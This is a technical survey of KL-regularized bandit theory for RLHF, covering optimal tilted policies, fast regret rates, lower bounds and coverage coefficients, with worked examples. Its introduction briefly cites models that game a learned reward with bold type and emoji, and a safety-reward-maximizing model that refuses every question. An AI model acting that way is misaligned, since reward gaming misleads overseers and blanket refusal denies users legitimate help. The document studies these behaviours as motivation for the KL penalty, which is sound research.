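# KL-regularized bandits as a model of language-model fine-tuning: fast regret rates and coverage by the reference policy

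## Fine-tuning a language model as a bandit problem with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the standard recipe. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a pretrained model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

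That last step includes a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training on reward alone tends to go wrong. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that maximizes a reward for safety tends to refuse every question. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that fill their answers with bold type and emoji to score higher on a learned reward. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

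Those reasons concern the quality of the finished model. Theoretical work, most of it since late 2024, has found that the learner may also need far fewer human judgements than classical results suggest if the penalty counts as part of the score. How much this matters for real language models depends on the theory's assumptions, starting with how it simplifies RLHF.

### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

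A bandit problem models learning by trial when each trial reveals only the outcome of the action taken. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), but the original application was medicine. A doctor chooses one of K treatments and learns how the patient fares under it, but not how the patient would have fared under another. In a contextual bandit, the doctor also sees the patient's chart before choosing. Formally, in each round t the learner sees a context x drawn from a fixed distribution, picks an action a, and receives a noisy reward with mean R(x,a). The learner does not know R. It chooses actions using a policy π, which assigns a probability π(a|x) to each action a in each context x.

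In RLHF, the prompt is the context, the whole response is one action, and the language model is the policy. The InstructGPT report calls this a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, receives the model's response, returns a reward, and ends the episode.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a finer-grained alternative alongside the bandit view, in which the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far. The reward still arrives only at the end. Adding a token changes the state in a perfectly predictable way, so the learner has no unknown dynamics to explore, which is the main reason to collapse the episode into a single action. The drawback is sparse feedback, because the learner receives one number for a whole text and can't tell from it which sentence led to a high reward.

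Fine-tuning is a bandit problem rather than ordinary supervised learning because the learner gets feedback only on responses it sampled. If the model almost never writes a certain excellent answer, raters will probably never see it, and the learner will get no feedback on it. Fine-tuning therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which samples from the starting model inform the learner about the responses that matter.

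### The penalized objective and its optimum

The fixed model from which the penalty measures distance is the reference policy, π0. For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy π from π0 is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(a|x)/π0(a|x)]. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π0 makes rare. The regularized objective is

J(π) = expected reward of π − (1/η)·KL(π‖π0),

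averaged over prompts. The number η > 0 is the inverse strength of the penalty. A small η ties the policy closely to π0; a large η makes departures cheap.

Practitioners usually write β for 1/η. This coefficient sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The notation differs between papers, and Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty coefficient itself. Their experimental setting of 0.1 therefore means β = 0.1, which is η = 10 in the convention of most later papers.

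The policy that maximizes J has a closed form:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(η·R(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The literature calls π* a Gibbs policy, or a tilted version of π0.

A short calculation shows why this is the optimum. Take logarithms in the formula and solve for the reward: R(x,a) = (1/η)·log[π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)] + (1/η)·log Z(x). Put this in place of R in the objective. The π0 terms cancel, which for one prompt leaves

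J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value is (1/η)·log Z.

For example, suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy nearly always gives the first, which is mediocre, and very rarely gives the third, which is excellent. Let η = 5.

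| Response | π0 | Reward R | π0·exp(5R) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.2 | 2.446 | 0.487 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.096 | 0.218 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.484 | 0.295 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 5.027, and dividing it by Z gives the last column. The optimal policy raises the probability of the third response from 1% to about 30%, and the mediocre response remains the most common. The optimal policy's value is J(π*) = (1/5)·log 5.027 ≈ 0.323. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so J(π0) is its average reward, 0.235. A policy that always gives the third response gets the full reward of 1.0, but its penalty is (1/5)·log 100 ≈ 0.921, so its value is J ≈ 0.079, which is lower than the value of the untrained reference policy.

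With η = 10 the optimum moves to roughly (0.028, 0.056, 0.917). The formula depends on η and R only through their product η·R, so a value of η (or β) is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. If π0 gives a response zero probability, the optimum does too, whatever the value of η. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that any policy that gives such a response positive probability has J = −∞.

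### Regret, sample complexity and the classical benchmarks

Regret is a learner's total loss over all rounds, and it can be measured with or without the KL penalty. Regularized regret is the sum over rounds of J(π*) − J(π_t), where π_t is the policy the learner plays in round t. Unregularized regret, the usual quantity in bandit theory, is the sum over rounds of the best achievable reward minus the reward obtained, with no KL term.

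A policy with zero regret on one measure can have substantial regret on the other. In the three-response example, π* has zero regularized regret in every round, but its average reward is about 0.50 when 1.0 was available. The policy that always gives the third response has zero unregularized regret, but its regularized regret is about 0.244 per round. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with very low regularized regret might not be optimal for unregularized regret.

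The other measure is sample complexity, the number of feedback samples the learner needs before it can output a policy whose J is within ε of J(π*). A regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity bound. If total regret after T rounds is of order √T, the average loss per round is of order 1/√T, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. If total regret is of order log T, the average loss is about (log T)/T, so it takes only about 1/ε rounds, up to a logarithm. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 rounds in the first case and 100 in the second, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The 1/ε rate is the "fast rate" claimed in the newer theory for the regularized score.

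The classical benchmark, for K actions and no KL term, is regret of order √(KT). Ji and colleagues credit Audibert and Bubeck (2009) with the first algorithm to reach it. The square root arises because rewards are noisy. The average of n rewards is off by about 1/√n, so telling apart two actions whose mean rewards differ by ε takes about 1/ε² trials of each. Sample complexity therefore scales with ε as 1/ε². Adding a KL term to the algorithm does not remove this limit if success is still measured by plain reward.

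If each possible response is an action, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens give K ≈ 10^470 actions. A bound that grows with √K is then vacuous, because a learner could try only a tiny fraction of the actions.

### What the theory assumes instead

We can avoid this problem by assuming that rewards have structure, so that a judgement on one response carries information about others. The learner starts with a reward class, a set of candidate functions R(x,a), and fits one of them to the data. Three assumptions appear in almost all of this literature.

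Realizability means that the true reward function belongs to the function class. This is an idealization when a neural reward model represents human preferences, and nobody can check it directly. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) relaxes the assumption by allowing a pointwise gap between the class and the true reward, and still measures performance by regularized regret.

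The rewards are also assumed to be bounded, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and some constant B. This assumption is easier to defend because, as Zhao and colleagues (2024) remark, anyone who trains an explicit reward model can clip or normalize its output. They add that methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences can't control the rewards this way.

The third assumption is that the learner has an oracle that can sample from the tilted policy for any estimated reward function. Because they assume this oracle, the theorems count human judgements but not computing time. Sampling from the tilted policy is hard despite its closed form, because Z(x) is a sum over all strings, and Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. One exact method is rejection sampling, which draws responses from π0 and accepts each with probability exp(−η·(best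 reward − its reward)). In the three-response example, this accepts about 3.4 percent of draws. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which the reward gap between the average and the best response is 1 and β = 0.1, and the acceptance rate is e^(−10), about one in 22,000. They propose moving from π0 to the tilted policy through a series of intermediate policies, so that more than a third of candidates are accepted at each step. In practice, most developers approximate the tilted policy by gradient training with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

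### Measuring a reward class: the linear case

When the reward class replaces the list of actions, the bounds need a substitute for K. Two quantities mostly fill this role, and both are easiest to understand when rewards are linear. Suppose a fixed map φ turns every prompt-response pair into a list of d features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), with unknown weights θ. The learner then has to find only d numbers, however many strings there are.

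The covering number N_R is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen tolerance of one of them, at every prompt and response. In the linear case it grows exponentially in d. With d = 10, features and weight vectors of length at most 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, a standard volume argument gives at most 21^10, or about 17 trillion, functions. But the bounds depend on the logarithm of N_R, which here is at most about 30. The logarithm appears because the chance of one wrong function fitting n observations better than the true one shrinks exponentially in n, so ruling out N wrong functions takes a number of samples proportional to log N. Many papers, including *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), assume a finite class and discuss the extension by covering numbers only in a remark.

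The eluder dimension d_R measures something else: how often new data can still surprise a learner who has fitted everything so far. Its definition starts from the uncertainty of a new pair (x,a) after data (x_1,a_1), (x_2,a_2) and so on:

U(x,a) = the largest value, over pairs R1, R2 in the class, of |R1(x,a) − R2(x,a)| / √(λ + Σ_i (R1(x_i,a_i) − R2(x_i,a_i))²).

The numerator measures how much two candidate functions differ on the new pair, and the sum in the denominator measures how much they differ on the old ones. λ is a small positive constant. U is large when two functions agree on all past data but differ on the new pair. The eluder dimension is the largest total of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T pairs. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the number of times out-of-sample data can "surprise" the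 model over T rounds.

If there are K actions with unrelated rewards between 0 and 1, and λ = 1, then U² is 1 the first time the learner tries an action, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third, and so on. The sum for each action grows logarithmically, so the eluder dimension is of order K·log T. According to Ji and colleagues, the log covering number is also of order K·log T, so the bound again depends on K when the class is unstructured. In the linear case, any new feature vector is a combination of at most d independent directions, and little uncertainty remains once the learner has explored those. The eluder dimension is then of order d·log T, however many responses there are.

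Xiong and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback needed depends on how complicated the reward is, not on the size of the language model. A reward for politeness might be simple, but it is much less clear whether a reward for general helpfulness is. Wang and colleagues caution that the eluder dimension can be large for rich function classes.

### Ratings and comparisons

Feedback in RLHF is either a rating or a comparison. A rating attaches a number to one response, such as a score from 1 to 5, or 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Ratings match the bandit model directly. A comparison records only which of two responses the rater prefers. The InstructGPT team trained its reward model on comparisons. Each labeler ranked 4 to 9 responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

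To learn a reward from comparisons one needs a link between the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b at

σ(R(x,a) − R(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, raters prefer each with probability 1/2. In the three-response example, raters would prefer the excellent response to the mediocre one with probability σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the second response to the first with probability σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57. That level of disagreement is plausible, since the training labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

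Preferences in this model depend only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of R. The optimal policy π* does not depend on that level either. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt multiplies every numerator in the formula for π* by the same factor, which cancels after division by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues use the same objective J under ratings and under Bradley-Terry comparisons, and only the estimation of R differs.

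Comparisons do require more data when rewards have a wide range. The curve σ is nearly flat far from zero, so a rater who prefers one response 99.3 percent of the time (a reward gap of 5) is hard to tell from one who prefers it 99.8 percent of the time (a gap of 6). For rewards up to B, the sample sizes in the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues therefore include a factor of e^B, and they describe such a factor as common in the RLHF literature. It is under 3 when B = 1 and about 22,000 when B = 10. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues uses ratings throughout, on the grounds that recent training for reasoning uses absolute rewards such as correctness and that known techniques extend the results to comparisons.

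### A penalized objective with the old rate

Xiong and colleagues combined these pieces into a formal account of RLHF. Earlier theory had mostly studied learners that maximize reward alone. The best policy for that objective is deterministic, which poorly describes a language model that should give varied answers. Xiong and colleagues therefore put the KL term into the objective. They assumed a linear reward with Bradley-Terry comparisons and analysed learning from a fixed dataset, from fresh feedback and from a mixture of the two.

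Their algorithm for fresh feedback runs in batches. The learner fits a reward to all comparisons so far and computes the corresponding tilted policy. It then picks a second policy that differs from the first in the feature directions where data are sparsest, provided the KL penalty for departing from the first policy does not exceed the information gained. For each prompt in the batch, it samples one response from each policy and asks a rater to compare them. After roughly d·log d batches of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons each, one of the tilted policies is within about ε of the optimum. Here γ is the slope of σ at the largest possible reward gap, so it accounts for the flattening of the curve. The total is d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on K, and it does not assume that existing data cover the good responses.

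However, halving the tolerated loss ε still quadruples the number of comparisons, as it would if the objective had no KL term.

The cause is how the proof splits the loss J(π*) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the tilted policy for the estimated reward R̂. Two terms measure the average error of R̂, one over responses drawn from π* and the other over responses drawn from π̂. The third term, −(1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂), can only reduce the loss, but the proof does not use it to derive the rate. The other two are proportional to the reward error, which n samples reduce only to the order of 1/√n, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Both papers by Zhao and colleagues identify the neglected KL term as the point where the earlier analysis reverts to ordinary bandit theory.

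## How the KL penalty makes the loss quadratic in reward error

Xiong and colleagues bounded the loss of a learned policy by the error in its estimated reward. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that the loss is at most proportional to the square of that error. This bound is much smaller for small errors, so an error of 0.01 gives a loss of at most roughly 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The argument starts with an exact formula for the loss of any policy, followed by a calculation of how far an error in the reward moves the policy.

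### The loss is a KL divergence from the optimum

The expression J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π*) already contains most of the first step. At π = π* the divergence is zero, so subtracting J(π) from J(π*) leaves

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η)·KL(π‖π*),

averaged over prompts. The expected reward and the penalty for leaving π0 have merged into a single distance from π*. The identity is exact, and it holds for every policy, however a developer trained it.

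In the three-response example, the policy that always gives the third response has a divergence of log(1/0.295) ≈ 1.22 from π*. One fifth of that is 0.244, which matches the loss calculated directly. A policy that never gives the third response, but keeps the other two in their optimal proportions, has a divergence of log(1/0.705) ≈ 0.35, so its loss is 0.070.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, derives the same identity and interprets it as showing what regularized regret measures. The loss is zero only when the learner's whole distribution over responses equals π*, so knowing which response is best is not enough.

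### From reward error to loss

Suppose the learner's estimate is R̂ = R + Δ, where Δ(x,a) is the error on each response, and suppose it plays exactly the tilted policy π̂ for R̂. Since π* and π̂ are both tilts of π0, π̂ is also a tilt of π*:

π̂(a|x) is proportional to π*(a|x)·exp(η·Δ(x,a)).

With η = 5, an error of 0.01 on one response changes its odds against the others by about 5 percent.

To find the divergence between π̂ and π*, introduce the error gradually. For γ between 0 and 1, let q_γ be the tilted policy for the reward R + γΔ, so that q_0 is π* and q_1 is π̂. Its normalizing constant relative to π* has the logarithm

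A(γ) = log Σ_a π*(a|x)·exp(ηγ·Δ(x,a)).

The derivatives of A have a simple meaning. The first, A′(γ), is η times the mean of Δ over responses drawn from q_γ. The second, A″(γ), is η² times the variance of Δ over the same responses. By definition, log[q_γ(a|x)/π*(a|x)] = ηγ·Δ(x,a) − A(γ), and averaging this under q_γ gives

KL(q_γ‖π*) = γ·A′(γ) − A(γ).

Now differentiate with respect to γ. The two A′ terms cancel, which leaves γ·A″(γ) = η²·γ·Var_γ(Δ), where Var_γ is the variance under q_γ. The divergence is zero at γ = 0, so integrating up to γ = 1 and dividing by η gives the loss:

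J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·∫ γ·Var_γ(Δ) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1.

This is still exact. A variance never exceeds the corresponding mean square, and the integral of γ is 1/2, so the loss is at most η/2 times the largest mean squared error along the path from π* to π̂.

Zhao and colleagues reach nearly the same result with the mean value theorem, which replaces the integral with the value at a single unknown γ. Their bound is η times the mean squared error under q_γ for that γ. (The equality in their lemma omits a factor of γ that appears in the proof, but the bound holds either way because γ is at most 1.) *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes a Taylor expansion combined with the mean value theorem as the traditional approach in this literature. That paper reverses the penalty, measuring the divergence of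 π0 from π, which requires a different decomposition.

The variance reflects the fact that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged.

For a learner that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, the worst-case loss is proportional to the estimation error. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, and the learner underrates the better one by 0.03. It switches entirely to the worse response and loses the full gap of 0.02. If the gap and the error are both half as large, it loses half as much. By contrast, a small error shifts the tilted policy's probabilities only slightly, and this has no first-order effect on J because J is flat at its maximum.

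The derivation assumes that the learner plays π̂ exactly. If gradient training stops at a different policy, the identity still gives that policy's loss, but part of the loss comes from imperfect optimization, and more feedback won't remove that part.

### Where the earlier analysis lost the square

In the three-response example, suppose the learner estimates the third reward as 0.9 instead of 1.0 and gets the other two right. Its policy becomes (0.551, 0.247, 0.203), and its loss is about 0.0044. If it estimates the third reward as 0.95, the loss is about 0.0012. Halving the error divides the loss by 3.7, and this factor approaches 4 as the error shrinks.

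The earlier proof splits the loss into two average reward errors and a KL term. It drops the KL term, then bounds each average reward error by an average absolute error. The table compares the true loss with what remains after each step.

| Error in the third reward | True loss | After dropping the KL term | After taking absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.0044 | 0.0093 | 0.0498 |
| 0.050 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0271 |
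| 0.025 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0141 |

Dropping the KL term only about doubles the bound, which still falls by a factor of nearly 4 in each row. In the last column, the bound is no longer quadratic. The averages of −Δ under π* and of Δ under π̂ nearly cancel because π̂ approaches π* as the error shrinks, and bounding them separately loses this cancellation. Both papers by Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of the quadratic rate to the dropped KL term, which is a little imprecise, although the cancellation does depend on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the two policies could be completely different no matter how small the error is.

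Zhao and colleagues give the rest of the older argument for data drawn from π0. The average error under the learned policy and the average under the optimal policy are each at most C_GL times the average under π0, where C_GL is the largest ratio by which any policy can raise a response's probability above its probability under π0 (100 in the example). The loss is therefore at most 2·C_GL times the average absolute error under π0. That error is of order 1/√n after n samples, so the loss is of order C_GL/√n, and reaching a loss of ε takes about C_GL²/ε² samples.

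### Why a squared error gives the fast rate

Fitting a reward function to n noisy ratings by least squares leaves a mean squared error of order 1/n. To see why, let S be the sum of Δ² over the n rated responses. The fitted function minimizes squared error over a set of candidates that includes the true reward, so its squared error on the ratings is no larger than the true reward's. Expanding the squares shows that S is at most twice the sum of Δ times the rating noise. Positive and negative noise mostly cancel, so with high probability that sum is at most of order √(S·log N_R) for every candidate function at once. S is therefore at most a constant times √(S·log N_R), which implies that S is at most of order log N_R, however large n is. The mean squared error is S/n, so it is at most of order (log N_R)/n.

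For ratings between 0 and B, Zhao and colleagues obtain a mean squared error of about 43·B²·log(2N_R/δ)/n, plus a small term for the tolerance of the cover, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This holds for fresh responses from the policy that supplied the data. If the quadratic bound could use this error directly, the loss would be of order η·log N_R/n, and reaching a loss of ε would take about η·log N_R/ε samples. The older argument takes the square root of the error before bounding the loss, which gives a rate of 1/√n.

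Suppose the ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 25 ratings of the third response estimate its reward to within about 0.1, and 100 ratings to within about 0.05. Quadrupling the ratings reduces the loss from about 0.0044 to about 0.0012, while the guarantee at the older rate would only halve.

The theorem describes how the number of ratings needed scales with ε, but its constants are far too large to predict real sample sizes. For the linear class with 10 features, where log N_R is about 30, with B = 1, η = 5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires more than 700,000 ratings to guarantee a loss of 0.01.

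### The error counts under a different policy

Regression controls the squared error averaged over the policy that supplied the data, but the loss depends on the squared error averaged over q_γ, which lies between π* and π̂. The learner does not know π*, and its first data usually come from π0.

In the example, an error of 0.1 on the third response adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error under π0, because π0 gives that response 1 percent of the time. An error of about 0.0105 on the first response adds the same amount. Regression on data from π0 therefore has the same average error in both cases, but the loss is 0.0044 for the error on the third response and about 0.00007 for the error on the first, a difference of more than a factor of 60.

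The mismatch is bounded, because when rewards lie between 0 and B, no tilted policy makes a response more than e^(ηB) times as likely as it is under π0. (Kang gives a two-sided bound for rewards between −B and B, with e^(2ηB).) Data from π0 alone therefore still give a loss of order 1/n, but the constant may be enormous. For B = 1, the factor is 148 when η = 5 and about 22,000 when η = 10. Much of the later work tries to replace this factor with something smaller. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, collect a second batch of data from an intermediate tilted policy.

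### No learner can do better than η/ε

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any η above 4, any ε below 1/256 and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(η·log N_R/ε, log N_R/ε²)

samples to bring its loss down to ε. They prove the same bound for comparisons.

The hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two responses each, and π0 gives each response with probability 1/2. One response has mean reward 1/2 and the other 1/2 + c, and the learner doesn't know which is which for any prompt. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N_R is proportional to M. Each rating is 0 or 1, and telling the two responses apart takes about 1/c² ratings per prompt, or M/c² in total.

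A learner that does not know which response to a prompt is better can split its probability evenly. The identity for the loss then gives a loss of (1/η)·KL(π0‖π*) on that prompt, which is about ηc²/8 when ηc is small. For this loss to be about ε, the gap c must be of order √(ε/η), so the number of ratings needed, M/c², is of order ηM/ε. When ηc is large, π* nearly always gives the better response, and the loss from an even split is proportional to c. The gap must then be of order ε, and the learner needs about M/ε² ratings.

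The proof switches between these cases at ε = 1/(64η). It requires η > 4 and ε < 1/256 only to keep the gap c below 1/4 in the two cases, so these conditions don't mark a change in how learning works.

Ignoring constants, η/ε is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is below 1/η. This threshold follows from the upper bounds on the loss. If no reward estimate is off by more than s, the quadratic bound is ηs²/2 and the linear bound is 2s. The quadratic bound is smaller only when s is below 4/η, and at s = 4/η both bounds equal 8/η, which is of order 1/η. When s is larger, errors in the estimated reward can change the odds between responses by a factor of e or more, and the learner behaves much like one that picks the response that looks best.

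The share of learning that happens at the fast rate therefore depends on η. In the example with η = 5, the untrained reference policy loses 0.088, which is already below the crossover at 0.2, so all improvement happens at the fast rate. With η = 100, the reference policy loses about 0.72 and the crossover is at 0.01, so almost all of the improvement happens before the fast rate begins. For a target of ε = 0.001, the factor multiplying log N_R is 10,000 when η = 10, compared with 1,000,000 at the classical rate. When η = 1,000, the two factors are equal, and the lower bound rules out any advantage from the penalty.

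This bound contains no coverage coefficient and applies even to learners that choose their own data. For learners limited to a fixed dataset from π0, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves a stricter lower bound of order η·C*·log N_R/ε for small ε, where C* measures only how well π0 covers the optimal policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient in that setting.

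### Earlier fast rates in pure exploration

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) obtained a 1/ε rate before it was shown for bandits or language models. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, they consider an agent that moves through S states over H steps, with A actions available at each step, and tries to make its path as unpredictable as possible. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁸S⁴A/ε episodes, and to their knowledge this was the first 1/ε rate obtained through regularization. With rewards and an entropy bonus of weight λ, the count becomes H⁸S⁴A/(λε). An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so λ corresponds to 1/η.

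Their proof relies on the same flatness at the optimum. The best regularized value is a smooth function of the estimated action values, and its gradient is the optimal policy. Errors in the estimates therefore cancel to first order, leaving a loss at each step of at most half the largest squared error over all actions. Estimates accurate to √ε are enough for a loss of ε, and they require about 1/ε samples. Taking the maximum over actions is harmless when there are few actions, but for a language model it would range over every possible string. The bound of Zhao and colleagues instead averages over responses that a tilted policy would produce.

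For a simpler method in the same paper, Tiapkin and colleagues proved only a 1/ε² rate, even with the regularized objective. A follow-up led by Tiapkin, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), improved that method's rate to H⁵S²A/(λε) and added a version for linear models, with a rate of H⁵d²/(λε) for d features. It also replaced the uniform reference with a policy that imitates expert demonstrations, and analysed a procedure close to RLHF that collects comparisons between samples from the imitation policy, fits a reward to them, and optimizes that reward with a KL penalty.

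The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues describes both works as exceptions to the slow rates in earlier theory, and notes that they concern pure exploration. In that setting, the learner must output a good policy after as few interactions as possible, and its performance along the way doesn't matter, whereas regret counts the shortfall in every round. The finite-state algorithms also mainly estimate how actions change the state, but for a language model this is known exactly because each action appends a token.

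Tiapkin and colleagues also explain why their result doesn't contradict the classical 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward. An entropy bonus of weight λ changes a policy's value by up to about λH. To come within ε of the best plain reward, the learner has to choose λ of order ε/H, which turns 1/(λε) into H/ε². In bandit terms, η has to grow like 1/ε, which puts the learner at the crossover.

A good reference policy relaxes this trade-off. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, with N demonstrations, the expert's divergence from the imitation policy shrinks as 1/N. The penalty can then be N times stronger without pulling the learner away from the expert's level of reward. The number of interactions needed for plain reward still grows as 1/ε², but it is divided by N.

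## What it means for the reference policy to cover good responses

A reward estimate fitted to data from π0 can have a larger error under the other policies that determine the loss, and a coverage coefficient limits how much larger. Three of the four coefficients used in this literature, global, local and single-policy coverage, compare the probabilities that two policies give to a response. The fourth, reward-based coverage, compares the rewards that two candidate reward functions give to it.

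### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

The global coverage coefficient is

C_GL = the largest value of π(a|x)/π0(a|x), over all policies π, prompts x and responses a.

If a reward estimate has a mean squared error of s under π0, its mean squared error under any other policy is at most C_GL·s. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so C_GL is 1 divided by the smallest probability that π0 gives to any response. In the three-response example, it is 1/0.01 = 100.

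C_GL is always at least K, the number of possible responses, because the K probabilities sum to one and so at least one of them is 1/K or less. Only a uniform π0 reaches this minimum. For responses of 100 tokens, C_GL is at least 10^470, the number of such strings, so a sample size proportional to it is meaningless. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but global coverage requires π0 to produce them about as often as anything else. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes global coverage as the most stringent requirement of this kind.

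Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider only policies near π0, because the KL penalty should keep the trained policy there. Their local KL-ball coefficient is

C_KL = the largest value of π(a|x)/π0(a|x), over policies whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most ρ.

In the example, π* has a divergence of about 0.89 from π0. Under a budget of ρ = 0.9, a policy can give the third response at most 33 percent of the time, so C_KL is about 33. Under a budget of 0.1, C_KL is about 8. Any budget above log 100 ≈ 4.6 allows every policy, so C_KL equals C_GL.

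A KL budget does little to limit the ratio for very rare responses. The divergence is an average of log ratios, so a policy can make a response vastly more likely as long as it still gives that response only occasionally. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio can be as large as exp(ρ/π(a|x)). With ρ = 1, a policy can give 10 percent of its probability to a response that π0 produces about 4.5 times in a million, a ratio of 22,000. With ρ = 10, the ratio can reach about 10^468 for a response with probability 10^−470 under π0. Song and colleagues therefore assume that C_KL is reasonably small. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses the same kind of condition, notes that the KL constraint determines which policies need coverage but does not bound the ratio.

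The definition has another weakness when there are many prompts, because it averages the divergence over prompts but takes the largest ratio at any single prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, each with the response probabilities from the example. A policy could always give the third response to one prompt and copy π0 on the other 999. Its average divergence would be 0.0046, but its largest ratio would be 100. Zhao and colleagues point out that the analysis by Song and colleagues requires the bound only for tilted policies, whose ratios cannot exceed e^(ηB) when rewards lie between 0 and B.

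Single-policy coverage considers only the optimal policy:

C* = the largest value of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x), over prompts and responses.

For the three responses in the example, the ratios are 0.54, 2.4 and 29.5, so C* is about 29.5. The average ratio over responses drawn from π* is about 9.5, because π* gives the other two responses 70 percent of the time. C* doesn't depend on how rarely π0 produces gibberish, since π* hardly ever produces it either. But the learner doesn't know π*, so even when C* is small, it may overrate a bad response that π0 almost never gives and move its policy towards that response. Song and colleagues conjecture that this makes single-policy coverage too weak for ordinary RLHF. It can be enough for a learner that deliberately underestimates uncertain rewards, as in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*.

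### Coverage as a comparison of reward functions

The three ratios treat a rare response as poorly covered even if ratings of common responses reveal its reward. Zhao and colleagues use a coefficient that takes this into account:

D² = the largest value of [R1(x,a) − R2(x,a)]² / (average of (R1 − R2)² under π0),

over pairs R1, R2 in the reward class and over prompts and responses. The average in the denominator covers prompts as well as responses. D² resembles the uncertainty U in the definition of the eluder dimension, with an average under π0 in place of a sum over past data. If the reward estimate has a mean squared error of s under π0, its squared error on every single response is at most D²·s.

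For an unrestricted reward class, the worst pair of functions differs only on the rarest response. In the example, this is the third response, which has probability 0.01, so D² = 1/0.01 = 100. With several prompts, the value for prompt x and response a is 1 divided by the product of the prompt's probability and π0(a|x).

Now suppose the learner knows that the third reward is exactly twice the second, as in the example. Two candidate functions that differ by 0.1 on the second response must then differ by 0.2 on the third. If they agree on the first, their average squared difference is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0013. Their squared difference on the third response is 0.04, so D² is 0.04/0.0013 ≈ 31. The three probability ratios are unchanged, but D² has dropped from 100 because every rating of the second response is now also evidence about the third.

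Comparisons show only differences in reward between responses. When the data are comparisons instead of ratings, Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from the reward difference for each prompt and replace the average squared difference with a variance. If the baseline is the mean under π0, the unrestricted value in the example is 99 instead of 100.

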